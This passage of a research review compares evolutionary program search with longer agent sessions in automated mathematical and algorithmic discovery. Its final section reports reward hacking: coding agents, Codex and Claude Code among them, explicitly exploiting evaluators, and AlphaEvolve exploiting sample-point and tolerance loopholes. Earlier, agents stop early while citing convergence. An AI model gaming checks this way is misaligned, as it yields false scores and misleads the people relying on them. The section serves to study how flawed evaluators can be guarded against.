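| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Agents | 110 | 369,600 | 2.63586 |

The agents matched AlphaEvolve's packing with both models, after about 4 million tokens ($38) with the stronger one. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget is better spent on thinking about each candidate than on producing more candidates.

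That conclusion is too general, because OpenEvolve did unusually badly in this test. Its best score, 2.54142, is exactly what the obvious arrangement gives. In the studies of simple baselines, both independent calls and repeated edits of the best program did much better, so short calls can solve this problem. The Vesper comparison mostly shows that OpenEvolve failed to solve it as configured there.

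Agents that reasoned more per candidate did not score higher. Those with the smaller model used about four times as many tokens per candidate as those with the stronger one, and did no better. With the stronger model, three of Vesper's four versions finished at the same score, 2.63599, although they produced between 338 and 742 candidates. The budget was probably so large for this problem that most versions had no improvements left to find.

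The number of candidates also understates how many trials the agents ran. An agent can run the evaluator on a draft and revise it before submitting, so one candidate may include many trials. In a single-call system, every trial counts as a candidate.

Tokens cost more in the agent runs, so Ishibashi and colleagues also compared the two systems at equal cost, about $392 each. OpenEvolve produced 4,239 candidates and still reached only 2.502. However, this run appears to have used GPT-5.2, judging by its price per token, and GPT-5.2 had done worse than GPT-5.2-Codex in the main test.

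### What an agent's own experiments add

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. Its system has three islands, each run by one agent in a single conversation that lasts for the whole search. The agent edits a program and submits it for scoring, and it can write and run up to ten experiments before each submission. It can also read any program the other islands have submitted. To find out what the experiments contribute, Peng and colleagues ran the same system with only the experiments switched off. They also ran OpenEvolve.

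One of their tasks was bin packing. The agents knew how the item sequences were generated but could not see the sequences used for scoring. The table gives the number of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, averaged over five runs (lower is better).

| Model | Agents with experiments | Agents without experiments | Single calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.4% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.5% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
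| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 6.0% | 6.1% |

Agents with experiments also did best on a second task, choosing which job each machine in a workshop should do next. They submitted 90 candidates per run, while OpenEvolve had 180 attempts.

The agents that could not run experiments did not differ significantly from single calls on either task with any model. This is surprising because, unlike single calls, they had a record of every program they had tried and its score, and they could choose what to build on. Five runs per method could easily miss a small benefit, but on these tasks a continuous memory was clearly worth much less than the ability to test an idea.

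Longer written reasoning did not make up for a lack of experiments either. When DeepSeek's model could not run anything, it wrote 15,000 to 27,000 tokens per request, mostly reasoning. When it could run experiments, it wrote about 1,000 tokens per request, though it made several requests per candidate. On bin packing, a run of OpenEvolve with this model cost $3.06, while a run with experiments cost $1.08 and found better rules.

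One of the GLM agents used an experiment to find where its first rule wasted space. The rule put each item into the fullest bin with room for it, and the agent tested it on 400 sequences it had generated to be similar to the hidden ones. Bins held 150 units and no item was smaller than 20, so a gap of less than 20 could never be filled. Such gaps made up 58% of the wasted space.

The agent then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units left would end up wasting. Below 20 units, U(L) is simply L. Above 20, it is only about 7 to 11, because later items usually fill most of the gap. Putting an item of size s into the bin changes its expected waste from U(L) to U(L − s), so the agent's new rule picks the bin with the highest value of

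U(L) − U(L − s)

Suppose U is about 9 for any gap above 20, and an item of size 40 could go into a bin with 55 units left or one with 90. The old rule chooses the first bin, which leaves a useless gap of 15 and has a value of 9 − 15 = −6. The new rule chooses the second, which leaves a usable gap of 50 and has a value of 0. The agent tuned U on its own sequences and submitted this rule as its first candidate, which cut the excess from 6.6% to 5.4%.

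A single call could in principle have written the same formula, but it could not have measured U. An evolutionary search might have found a similar table of numbers by trying many variations. The agent needed only one submission because it had worked out what was wrong with the old rule.

Peng and colleagues also tested how well systems discover equations from data, with one run on each of 12 problems. Agents with experiments recovered 11 of the equations, in some cases with negligible extra terms. Agents without experiments recovered six and cost almost twice as much ($12.12 compared with $6.54). LLM-SR, an evolutionary system that uses single calls, recovered three and cost $111.

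In one of these problems, the equation contained a wave of unknown frequency. Agents that could run experiments scanned possible frequencies on the data and found the exact equation by their first or second submission. An agent that couldn't run experiments tested its guesses on the evaluator instead, starting with its 54th submission, and came close enough at its 107th. So a search can partly replace an experiment by submitting many candidates, as long as evaluation takes little time and compute.

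Peng and colleagues report that other systems lost accuracy in similar tests. SR-Scientist, a single agent that searches for equations, fitted 63.6% of its problems with a data analysis tool and 35.7% without it, though the drop was smaller for two other models. ReASearch, another single agent, lost a third of its accuracy on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles when it could not run Python.

The size of the benefit from experiments depends on how one counts the budget. A run of AgenticEvolve cost roughly 3 to 13 times as much with experiments as without them. At equal cost, agents that ran experiments still did better on bin packing with every model. On the workshop task, agents without experiments improved faster at first. With two of the models, agents that ran experiments caught up only after spending more than the full cost of a run without experiments. With GLM's model, single calls did about as well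 as agents at the same cost. Nobody has tested whether agents without experiments would close the gap if they spent the savings on more submissions. All three models were small, and the benefit may be larger or smaller for stronger ones.

### One long session or many fresh ones

These results favor giving the model room to work on each candidate, but they do not settle whether one agent should then do the whole job. Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026), in *AGENTGA*, compared one long session with many shorter ones on 16 Kaggle competitions in which teams predict values from tables of data. All the agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash and the same software, and each method had a nominal allowance of 180 experiments per competition:

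- A single agent had the whole allowance in one conversation.
- Fresh agents worked in up to 20 rounds of three. Each was asked for three new experiments and started from scratch, and the system kept the best solutions.
- Fresh agents worked in the same way, but most received a copy of an earlier agent's workspace, with its code, notes and record of attempts.

The single agent beat an average of 61.2% of the human teams on Kaggle's leaderboard. Fresh agents that inherited no earlier work beat 65.8%, or 67.3% if they used all 20 rounds instead of stopping after three without improvement. Fresh agents that inherited earlier work beat 71.1%. AIDE, which searches over programs without such agent sessions, beat 57.6% with its much smaller default budget.

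The single agent stopped before using 90% of its allowance in 14 of the 16 competitions. The median run had 22.5 experiments, an eighth of what was possible. The typical conversation reached only about 60% of the model's context limit, so the agent still had room to continue. In 13 of the 14 runs that stopped early, the agent noted the unused allowance in its final check, and in 11 of those 13 it gave convergence or noise as the reason for stopping.

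Stopping usually wasn't justified. Eleven of the 14 agents had found their best solution in the last fifth of their experiments, so they were probably still improving when they stopped. In 11 of the 14 competitions, the agents that inherited work later reached a better internal score. Tan and colleagues suspect that models conclude too early that they are done because training rarely includes tasks with hundreds of experiments, but they have not tested this.

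The comparison is therefore weak evidence that long sessions make an agent reason worse. It mainly shows that this agent stopped early and that a simple program can work around this by starting another agent. The programs that restarted agents also used far more computing. The version with inheritance ran 4.7 times as many experiments as the single agent, and its model calls cost 20.7 times as much, though still under $10 per competition.

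Two competitions had a large effect on the averages. On one about bicycle rentals, the single agent beat only 11% of teams, while both kinds of fresh agents beat 93%. Without that competition, the averages are 64.6% for the single agent, 63.9% for fresh agents without inheritance and 69.7% for those with it, so starting afresh has no advantage by itself. But on another competition, the single agent beat 68% of teams and the fresh agents less than 30%, perhaps because the internal score predicted the final ranking poorly. Without either competition, the averages are 64.3%, 66.5% and 72.8%, the same order as when both are included.

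The average was 5.4 points higher with inheritance, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 12.3. Tan and colleagues warn that their results do not isolate inheritance as the cause. The number of experiments probably does not explain the gain, since the fresh agents without inheritance ran 4,007 over the 20 rounds and those with it ran 3,286. But model calls for all 16 competitions cost $155 with inheritance and $74 without it, so the agents with inheritance may have done more work per experiment.

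The records of the agents' actions make it more plausible that inheritance had an effect. Every agent that inherited a workspace looked at the summary and the list of earlier attempts, and 92% looked at the code. They usually began reading inherited material almost at once and spent about a seventh of their actions on it. They also remained selective, consulting the workspace about as often even as it typically grew from 105 text files to 308 over a search.

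### Agents that choose what to build on

In AgentGA, a program still selects the earlier work that each agent receives. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) leaves this choice to the agent as well. The system stores every candidate, idea and lesson in a database that the agent can query. The agent decides what to read, runs experiments, and submits a candidate. It then receives the score, the distance from the target and the number of submissions left. When an agent stops making progress, it writes down a lesson, including what it learned from experiments that never led to a submission, and ends its session. A fresh agent then continues with the same database and any tools that earlier agents wrote.

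CORAL, which Ao Qu and others developed earlier in 2026, also lets agents direct the search. According to Farahbakhsh and colleagues, its agents run for a long time and share their attempts, notes and skills as files. Peng and colleagues report that CORAL's developers found agents tended to improve more when they checked their own work, but did not test what happens without such checks.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared both systems with evolutionary search on a task that Anthropic once gave to job applicants, speeding up a program for a simulated processor. Each system could spend $100 on Claude Opus 5. AgentDiscover got the program down to 960 processor cycles and CORAL to 1,148, while three systems that make single calls reached 1,098 (EvoX), 1,174 (OpenEvolve) and 1,187 (ShinkaEvolve). AgentDiscover beat the other systems' best results after spending $25. But EvoX beat CORAL, so letting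 agents run the search does not always produce better results than single calls.

They did better as a group on five past programming contests from AtCoder, a Japanese competition site. With equal spending on each contest, CORAL beat OpenEvolve and EvoX on all five, and AgentDiscover beat CORAL on four. AgentDiscover also matched or beat every other system on 11 problems in mathematics and computer systems. But those runs were limited to 100 submissions instead of a sum of money, which favors systems that can experiment before they submit. Each result in these comparisons comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to luck.

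These comparisons do not show which part of AgentDiscover helps, because nobody ran it without its database. Farahbakhsh and colleagues did examine three other parts:

- **Fresh sessions.** When a search had gone more than five submissions without progress, it was more likely to improve after a new session began. This was not a controlled test, since the agents themselves mostly decided when to stop.
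- **Parallel agents.** Four agents sharing a database found good solutions sooner than one, but showed no clear advantage for the same money.
- **Guidance from a second agent.** This agent reads the records of earlier sessions and writes advice on how to search. From the same starting point, new agents beat the previous best within two submissions in 73% of 15 cases with advice and 33% without it. After two more sessions, the run with advice was ahead in 10 cases, tied in two and behind in three.

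The guidance test is the best evidence here that knowledge from past sessions helps, but its 15 cases came from only five original runs. The model that wrote the advice was also stronger than the one that followed it, so part of the gain may have come from the stronger model's own knowledge of the problem.

The Vesper study found no clear benefit from a database of past attempts. Adding the database lowered the score in two of four comparisons, left it unchanged in one, and raised it by 0.0001 in the other. Ishibashi and colleagues suggest that reading the database used tokens that could have been used to generate more candidates.

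### A scientific method that did not help

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) went further than a database and made an agent follow the scientific method. In each round, the agent had to write a hypothesis, predict the score, change the program, test it, and explain any difference from the prediction. The task was to write an algorithm that finds the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. One resulting algorithm was more accurate than STREME, a standard tool, and 11 times as fast.

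Smith notes that this took about 2,100 model invocations, whereas FunSearch needed two million programs for one of its results. These counts are almost useless for comparing the two methods, because the problems and models were different. An invocation here was also a whole agent session, averaging about 106,000 tokens, while a FunSearch call wrote a single short function.

Smith then ran a much more informative, preregistered experiment. He tested ten versions of the system, most with part of the procedure removed, and ran each version ten times for at least 15 rounds. To see whether the rounds built on each other, Smith also ran about 200 independent sessions with the same model (GLM-4.7) and calculated how well the best of 15 would score. The scores after 15 rounds were as follows.

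| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Minimal prompt: the problem, the evaluator's interface, a baseline and the last attempt | 0.890 |
| Without explaining failed predictions | 0.854 |
| Without notes on causes | 0.849 |
| Best of 15 independent sessions | 0.846 |
| Complete procedure | 0.794 |

Seven of the ten versions did not beat independent sessions that used a prompt without the procedure. The complete procedure did clearly worse than independent sessions and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The average score was higher without the file where the agent kept its notes on causes, though ten runs were too few to establish a difference of that size. The actual score fell inside the agents' predicted range only about a third to three-fifths of the time, and this rate did not improve during a run.

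Smith concludes that agents do not reason their way beyond what they learned in training, and that automated research amounts to "sampling, selection, and remixing". The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. In each independent session, an agent worked for about a million tokens, tested its own code and could search the web. Smith therefore compared long reasoning with even longer reasoning, and found that the extra length, spent on a prescribed routine, did not help. A comparison with short calls might have given a very different result.

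The minimal prompt's lead did not hold on other data, which weakens the case that a search only needs to pass on the last attempt. When Smith tested the saved programs on 53 proteins not used in the search, the best program from the minimal prompt scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the best from the complete procedure and 0.876 for the best from an independent session.

### How long one session should be

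The five studies held different things equal, which partly explains their different results:

| Study | Task | Held equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishibashi and colleagues | Packing 26 circles | Model, 40 million tokens | Agents 2.636, single calls 2.541 (better of two runs) |
| Peng and colleagues | Bin packing and job scheduling | Model, number of submissions (for the two agent versions) | Agents with experiments did best; agents without them were no better than single calls (five runs) |
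| Tan and colleagues | 16 Kaggle competitions | Model, nominal allowance of 180 experiments | One agent 61.2%, fresh agents 65.8%, fresh agents with inherited work 71.1% |
| Farahbakhsh and colleagues | Speeding up a program | Model, $100 | AgentDiscover 960 cycles, EvoX 1,098, CORAL 1,148 (one run) |
| Smith | Finding DNA patterns | Model, 15 evaluations | Minimal prompt 0.890, independent sessions 0.846, complete procedure 0.794 (ten runs per version) |

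Longer reasoning seems to help a search, even on problems with a good evaluator. A session should at least be long enough for the agent to test an idea, find out why it fails and correct it. The agent cannot do this in a single call, and the AgenticEvolve results suggest that testing and correcting ideas helps more than a long memory or a long chain of thought.

The best upper limit on session length is unknown. No study varied session length while keeping everything else the same, and the closest one had a single agent that stopped early. The successful systems also differ widely. AgentGA required each agent to run three new experiments, AgentDiscover allowed many hours and 5 to 25 submissions per session, and AgenticEvolve kept each conversation going for the whole search.

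Cost gives one reason to stop and start again. Every request in a session resends the whole conversation, so if the conversation starts with b tokens and grows by a tokens per request, n requests read about

b·n + a·n²/2

tokens in total. The typical agent in AgentGA started with about 5,600 tokens and added about 520 per request over 126 requests, which comes to about 4.8 million. Ten such sessions would read 48 million tokens, while one session ten times as long would read more than 400 million, if the model could hold such a conversation at all.

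Model providers charge much less for text they have recently processed, which makes long conversations affordable. In AgenticEvolve, 99% of the tokens read were discounted in this way, and an average run on the bin-packing and scheduling tasks cost at most $4.50. Rereading these tokens still made up around four-fifths of the cost with two of the three models. From the fifth submission on, AgentDiscover's reply warns the agent if a fresh session would probably be cheaper.

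### What should pass between sessions

The evidence is strongest for passing on working code together with the scores of earlier attempts. The AgentGA agents that inherited this material did best, and every evolutionary system passes on at least the code. The evidence for passing on written explanations is much weaker. Vesper's database and Smith's notes did not help, and the advice in AgentDiscover came from a stronger model.

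That may be because, on all of these tasks, a program and its score contain most of the information the next agent needs, and repeating a failed experiment takes little time or money. None of these studies included a task with slow or expensive tests, where a record of failures should be far more useful.

How an agent receives the notes probably also matters. Smith's agent had to fill in a form every round, even when it had nothing useful to write. In AgentDiscover, an agent writes one lesson at the end of a session, and later agents can look up what they want. This seems more sensible, but nobody has compared the two on the same task.

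### Less need for coherence

Combining agents with search reduces the need for long-horizon coherence without removing it. Within a session, the agent still has to keep track of its goal and plan while it writes experiments, interprets them and revises its program. The agent that worked out the bin-packing rule, for example, ran ten experiments in a row, and the later ones depended on the results of the earlier ones. A model that could only handle tasks of a few minutes would be of little use in such a system.

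The systems no longer need one agent that stays coherent for the whole project. Files and databases hold the results, the evaluator keeps the goal fixed, and a program starts a new agent when the old one stops. This makes up for some typical failures. For example, the single agents in AgentGA stopped pursuing their goal with most of their allowance unused, and starting fresh agents largely solved this. Even AgenticEvolve's permanent agents relied on a similar handover. In half of the runs on bin packing and job scheduling, at least one conversation grew so long that the agent had to replace it with a summary of failed approaches, findings and its current plan.

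A new agent can take over so easily because it can use the score to identify the best inherited program and to check whether its own changes are improvements. In a project without such a score, it would have to judge from its predecessors' notes whether they were on the right track, and a mistaken belief could pass uncorrected from one session to the next. Coherence across sessions would then depend on the agents' own judgment, which none of these experiments tested.

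## Open problems solved by extended reasoning

In 2026, language models solved open mathematical problems without a program scoring their attempts along the way. A model typically worked on one problem for hours and produced a proof or construction, which people or proof-checking software then examined. Many of these results are general proofs, whereas AlphaEvolve mostly finds constructions.

Most developers have published little about how they obtained these results, so it is often unclear how much the results depended on one long chain of reasoning rather than on many parallel attempts, several cooperating agents or people steering the model.

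### Knuth's cycles and Aletheia's proofs

The computer scientist Donald Knuth was interested in a network of m³ points arranged in a cube. Each point has three one-way links, one step along each axis, and links that leave the cube on one side re-enter on the opposite side. A Hamiltonian cycle visits every point once and returns to its start. The problem is to find a rule that divides all the links among three such cycles for a cube of any size. Claude Opus 4.6 found a rule for odd m after 31 explorations, and Knuth wrote the proof. Wang, Motwani and colleagues class the result as human-AI collaboration in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026).

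A scored search could plausibly have found this rule. A program can follow the links for a given m and count the cycles. For m = 3, a correct rule gives three cycles of 27 points, while a wrong one may give more cycles that are shorter, so the count can serve as a partial score. AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode suits such a problem, though proving the rule for all odd m would still have required another method.

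Google DeepMind's Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language, using a language model to draft, check and revise each solution. As in evolutionary search, a check decides whether a draft survives, but here a language model judges the argument and no program runs the candidate. Wang and colleagues report that Aletheia has produced several papers with minimal human intervention, though DeepMind describes its work on Erdős problems as "semi-autonomous" in the paper's title.

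Aletheia also solved six of the ten problems in the first round of First Proof, according to a majority of the experts who assessed its answers. The mathematicians who contributed the problems had already proved the answers and kept the proofs unpublished, so the problems were not fully open. No proof checker, such as Lean, confirmed the six solutions.

### Sixty-eight Erdős problems on a fixed budget

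Individual successes reveal little about how often models fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark that also counts failures. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research institute, and Thomas Bloom is a mathematician who maintains a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, selecting those he considered especially difficult and interesting. A person who settled any of them could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal.

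Each conjecture is a statement in Lean, and the model has to prove either the statement or its negation. A separate program rechecks the whole proof, so the model cannot succeed by altering the statement or adding an assumption. The model works as a coding agent with Lean, Python, algebra software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work. No person helps, but the agent can keep notes and delegate parts of the job to subagents, so an attempt need not be a single chain of reasoning. Lean can confirm a lemma along the way, but it cannot show whether the lemma brings the agent closer to settling the conjecture.

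Of the five models tested, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

Astra also solved a third problem in that run, for $405, but Epoch later excluded this solution because it had cost more than the official budget of $300. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra could therefore spend up to $572 on a problem. Excluding the solution doesn't fully correct for this, because Astra paced its work by a budget that looked larger than the official one.

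Epoch then made further attempts with the same model, many with bigger budgets or a different agent setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | What Astra showed | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums can be denser than Erdős conjectured | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
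| 74 | A graph that is close enough to two-colorable needs at most three colors | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from a set of n numbers have many different prime factors | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | A graph with enough links contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Certain graph problems can have any rational growth rate from 1 up to 2 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

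All these attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Adamczewski and Bloom do not treat the five solved problems as a benchmark score, because budgets and numbers of attempts varied.

Astra solved two problems on every attempt and three on only some attempts. It solved none of 56 others in a total of 172 attempts. Repeating a long attempt from scratch therefore helped with only a few problems, as METR's results would suggest. An evolutionary search could not have built on the failed proofs either, because they have no score.

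Requiring proofs in Lean probably lowers the results a good deal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites another Erdős problem, on points at distance 1 from each other. An OpenAI model's proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

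### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%.

OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The typical result therefore could not have used thousands of cooperating agents. OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents for its earlier claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, at a reported cost of millions of dollars, according to The Indian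 Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Two of the most striking October results also departed from the standard procedure. One is a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8.

A single agent can still try many approaches in one session. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these compressed accounts "reasoning traces". They say OpenAI also published prompts for these ten, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* cites a report that it published none. For the great majority of results, outsiders know roughly how much computing the model used but not how it used it.

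The success rate is also uncertain. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. But OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so the model may have solved more. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company has not disclosed which problems the model failed to solve. If the unsuccessful attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, each published family took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, costing roughly $1,100 to $11,000. Epoch's figure of $10,000 per solution falls within this range, although its agents had to write their proofs in Lean.

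At release, 127 of the 372 main results had a Lean proof, and within days the share rose to about 42%. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. By 10 October nobody had done so for the collection. This is a minor concern for the zeta result, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function. An outside user has also rerun the Lean check on that result.

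Results without a Lean proof need more caution. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). An error in one manuscript can also affect others that rely on it. The model's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, a question about equations with fractional solutions, relies on two other new results in the collection that nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

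The release is strong evidence against the claim that longer reasoning adds nothing to search, because more than 150 results have Lean proofs and the reported procedure included no scoring program. This holds even if a large fraction of the unchecked proofs fail. The release is weaker evidence about how a single chain of reasoning compares with several attempts or agents, because the company has not published the records needed to compare them.

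### Which results a scored search could have reached

Of the five Erdős problems that Astra solved, problem 1 fits evolutionary search best. It concerns sets of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} qualify, and the second is denser because its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number, N, is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, so N/2^n is a natural score. It is 0.5 for the first set and about 0.44 for the second, and the best construction before Astra's reached 0.22002.

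A search could try to lower this ratio, and a single set with a ratio below 0.22002 would be a new record. Doubling every number in that set and including 1 gives a set of n + 1 numbers with the same ratio, so the improvement carries over to larger sets. But no finite set could refute the conjecture, which is only that the ratio has some lower limit above zero. Astra refuted it by proving that the ratio can get arbitrarily close to zero. The proof does not show how large the sets have to be, and they may be far too large for a program to check.

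Epoch AI describes Astra's answer to problem 74 as a counterexample, but a search's evaluator could not have confirmed it by testing graphs, however many it tried. The conjecture concerned graphs (networks of points and links) in which any n points can be two-colored, so that linked points have different colors, after deleting at most f(n) links. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such graphs can need infinitely many colors however slowly f grows. Astra's counterexample is a function f, with a proof that every graph meeting the condition needs at most three colors.

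The other three results offer even less to score. Problem 548 asks for a proof that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points (a tree is a connected graph without loops). Astra counted certain arrangements of the graph's points in two ways. If the graph has m links, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! arrangements. If the graph lacks some tree with k points, there are at most (k − 2)n!. A graph that lacks such a tree therefore has m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, which proves the conjecture. An evaluator that tested the conjecture on examples would never find a counterexample, and a draft with only one of the counts would prove nothing about it.

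Proofs can sometimes be ranked once they exist. Astra's three proofs of problem 126 showed that the number of prime factors grows at least as fast as n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2), respectively. A search could use the exponent as its score to look for a stronger proof, but it would first need a complete proof, and finding one was the open problem.

Larger collections suggest that constructions make up a minority of recent solutions. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 78 (21%) are counterexamples. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collected 110 problems that people or AI systems solved during the year, and confirmed 85 of the solutions by computer. Ten of these rested on a finite object that a program could check directly, and 75 on a Lean proof. Among 90 problems still open, a finite object could settle 38 in one direction, for example by refuting the conjecture.

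These figures suggest that a search for scored constructions would have missed most of the recent results, but they measure only roughly what search could reach. Some counterexamples cannot be checked by running them, as in problem 74, and some proofs depend on a construction that a search might have found. The collections are also not random samples of mathematics.

### Benchmarks that could test both methods

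Several benchmarks already have the open problems and automatic checkers that a fair comparison of search with longer reasoning would need. HorizonMath, which Wang and colleagues introduced, contains 113 problems, of which all but ten are unsolved. It checks answers in three ways:

- **Exact formulas.** The answer must match a known numerical value, usually to 20 digits.
- **Better constructions.** The answer must beat the best published result.
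- **Existence.** The answer must be an object with every required property, such as three 10 × 10 Latin squares that are compatible in a specified way.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 13 of the problems at its highest reasoning setting, including six that had been open. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved three of those six. Two of the six solutions improved a published bound, and the other four were exact formulas. Each model normally gave one answer per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol used about 37,000 tokens on average. A single response was therefore enough to improve some published bounds, while AlphaEvolve uses thousands of calls for this kind of result.

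The problems with exact formulas show that an answer can be easy to check and still hard to search for. One asked for a formula for an integral that equals about 1.77425. The answer is

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

where Γ is a standard function that extends factorials to fractions. A wrong formula could agree with the first six digits by coincidence and have nothing in common with this one. Scoring candidates by numerical closeness could therefore send a search in the wrong direction. GPT-5.4 Pro instead supplied a derivation that transforms the integral step by step.

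Problems that ask for better constructions would make a fairer test. One asks for seven rows of six increasing whole numbers, each row starting at 0, with the largest number as small as possible. The differences between numbers in the same row must all be distinct across the seven rows. The published record is 112, and because the rows produce 105 differences, the largest number cannot be below 105. The official score can improve only in whole steps, but an evaluator could also count repeated differences in an attempt at 111 and reward candidates for having fewer. The test's designer would have to decide whether to allow this extra score, and that decision could matter more than the choice of search method.

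The checkers have weaknesses too. Many answers matched HorizonMath's numerical values by forbidden means, such as calculating the number instead of finding a formula. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 50 such answers when it ran as a coding agent. A language model screens for these violations, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it makes mistakes, which could mislead a search.

Each problem in Epoch's other set of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has its own checking program. In July, Epoch removed two problems because their checkers could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form. GPT-5.4 Pro had the first success on this set, finding a better construction for a problem about hypergraphs, whose links can join more than two points. Two people guided it with a prompting method they had developed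 on Erdős problems, according to AI Beat's *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026). A comparison of search with unaided reasoning would have to exclude such help or give it to both.

Tests on solved problems are also hard to interpret when agents can look up the published solutions. Yao and colleagues tested seven agents on 40 recently solved problems. Without access to outside material, each agent solved between zero and seven, mostly the same three problems, whose answers are short constructions. With web access, the best agent solved 27, nearly always because it had found the published solution. The agents also tended to give up on hard problems before their time ran out, as the single agent in the AgentGA study did. A comparison that let them stop early would understate what longer reasoning can achieve.

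## Evaluators that reward the wrong thing

An evaluator exploit is a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without solving the intended problem. The forbidden answers that models gave on HorizonMath are an example. Exploits can do more damage in an evolutionary search, but coding agents also produce them in other settings. On the benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025), both Codex and Claude Code explicitly exploited the evaluator.

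### How a false score spreads

Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 triggers a flaw in the evaluator. Someone who tests a handful of programs will probably never notice, but a search that generates 2,000 candidates has an 86% chance of producing at least one that triggers it. This can happen without the model trying to exploit the flaw, since an ordinary bug is enough if the evaluator scores its effect as an improvement.

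Selection then spreads the exploit to other programs. In their circle-packing tests of Vesper, Ishibashi and colleagues used islands of at most five programs, and 70% of the time the search chose its next parent from the top-scoring 20%. In a full island, that 20% is a single program, so a program with a falsely high score could be chosen as the parent about 70% of the time. After every 50 candidates, each island also sent copies of its best programs to neighboring islands.

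The search in those tests could still find good solutions despite exploits. Versions with GPT-5.2-Codex and no check for exploits found the study's best packing, with radii adding up to 2.63599, even though their top recorded score was over 10 billion. That score is impossible because the circles cannot fit in the square if their radii add up to more than about 2.88. These versions may have found the best packing before the exploit appeared, or on an island that the exploit had not reached.

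### Gaps in mathematical evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues, in their study of 67 problems, observed a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the setup instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at sample points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function −sin²(1000πx) passes because it is zero at all these points, though it is negative everywhere between them. If negative values improve the score, selection will favor functions that are negative between the test points.

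Tolerances cause similar trouble. Tao, one of the study's authors, writes in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the team's evaluators. In one problem, the goal was to find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The first evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal, which made the problem trivial. Five corners crowded into a spot narrower than the tolerance all pass, because the distances between them are all close to zero.

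An evaluator can also test only part of the task. For the tiling problem from the Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt called for a method that worked on grids of every size, but the evaluator tested only sizes that are perfect squares. One resulting program was optimal on those sizes but unreliable on others. It scored well without any trick because its performance on other sizes did not count.

Evaluators that rely on cheap language models were especially easy to exploit. In one experiment, each candidate was a program that questioned three guards and then opened one of three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind door A. Cheap models played the guards, and a program's score was its average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

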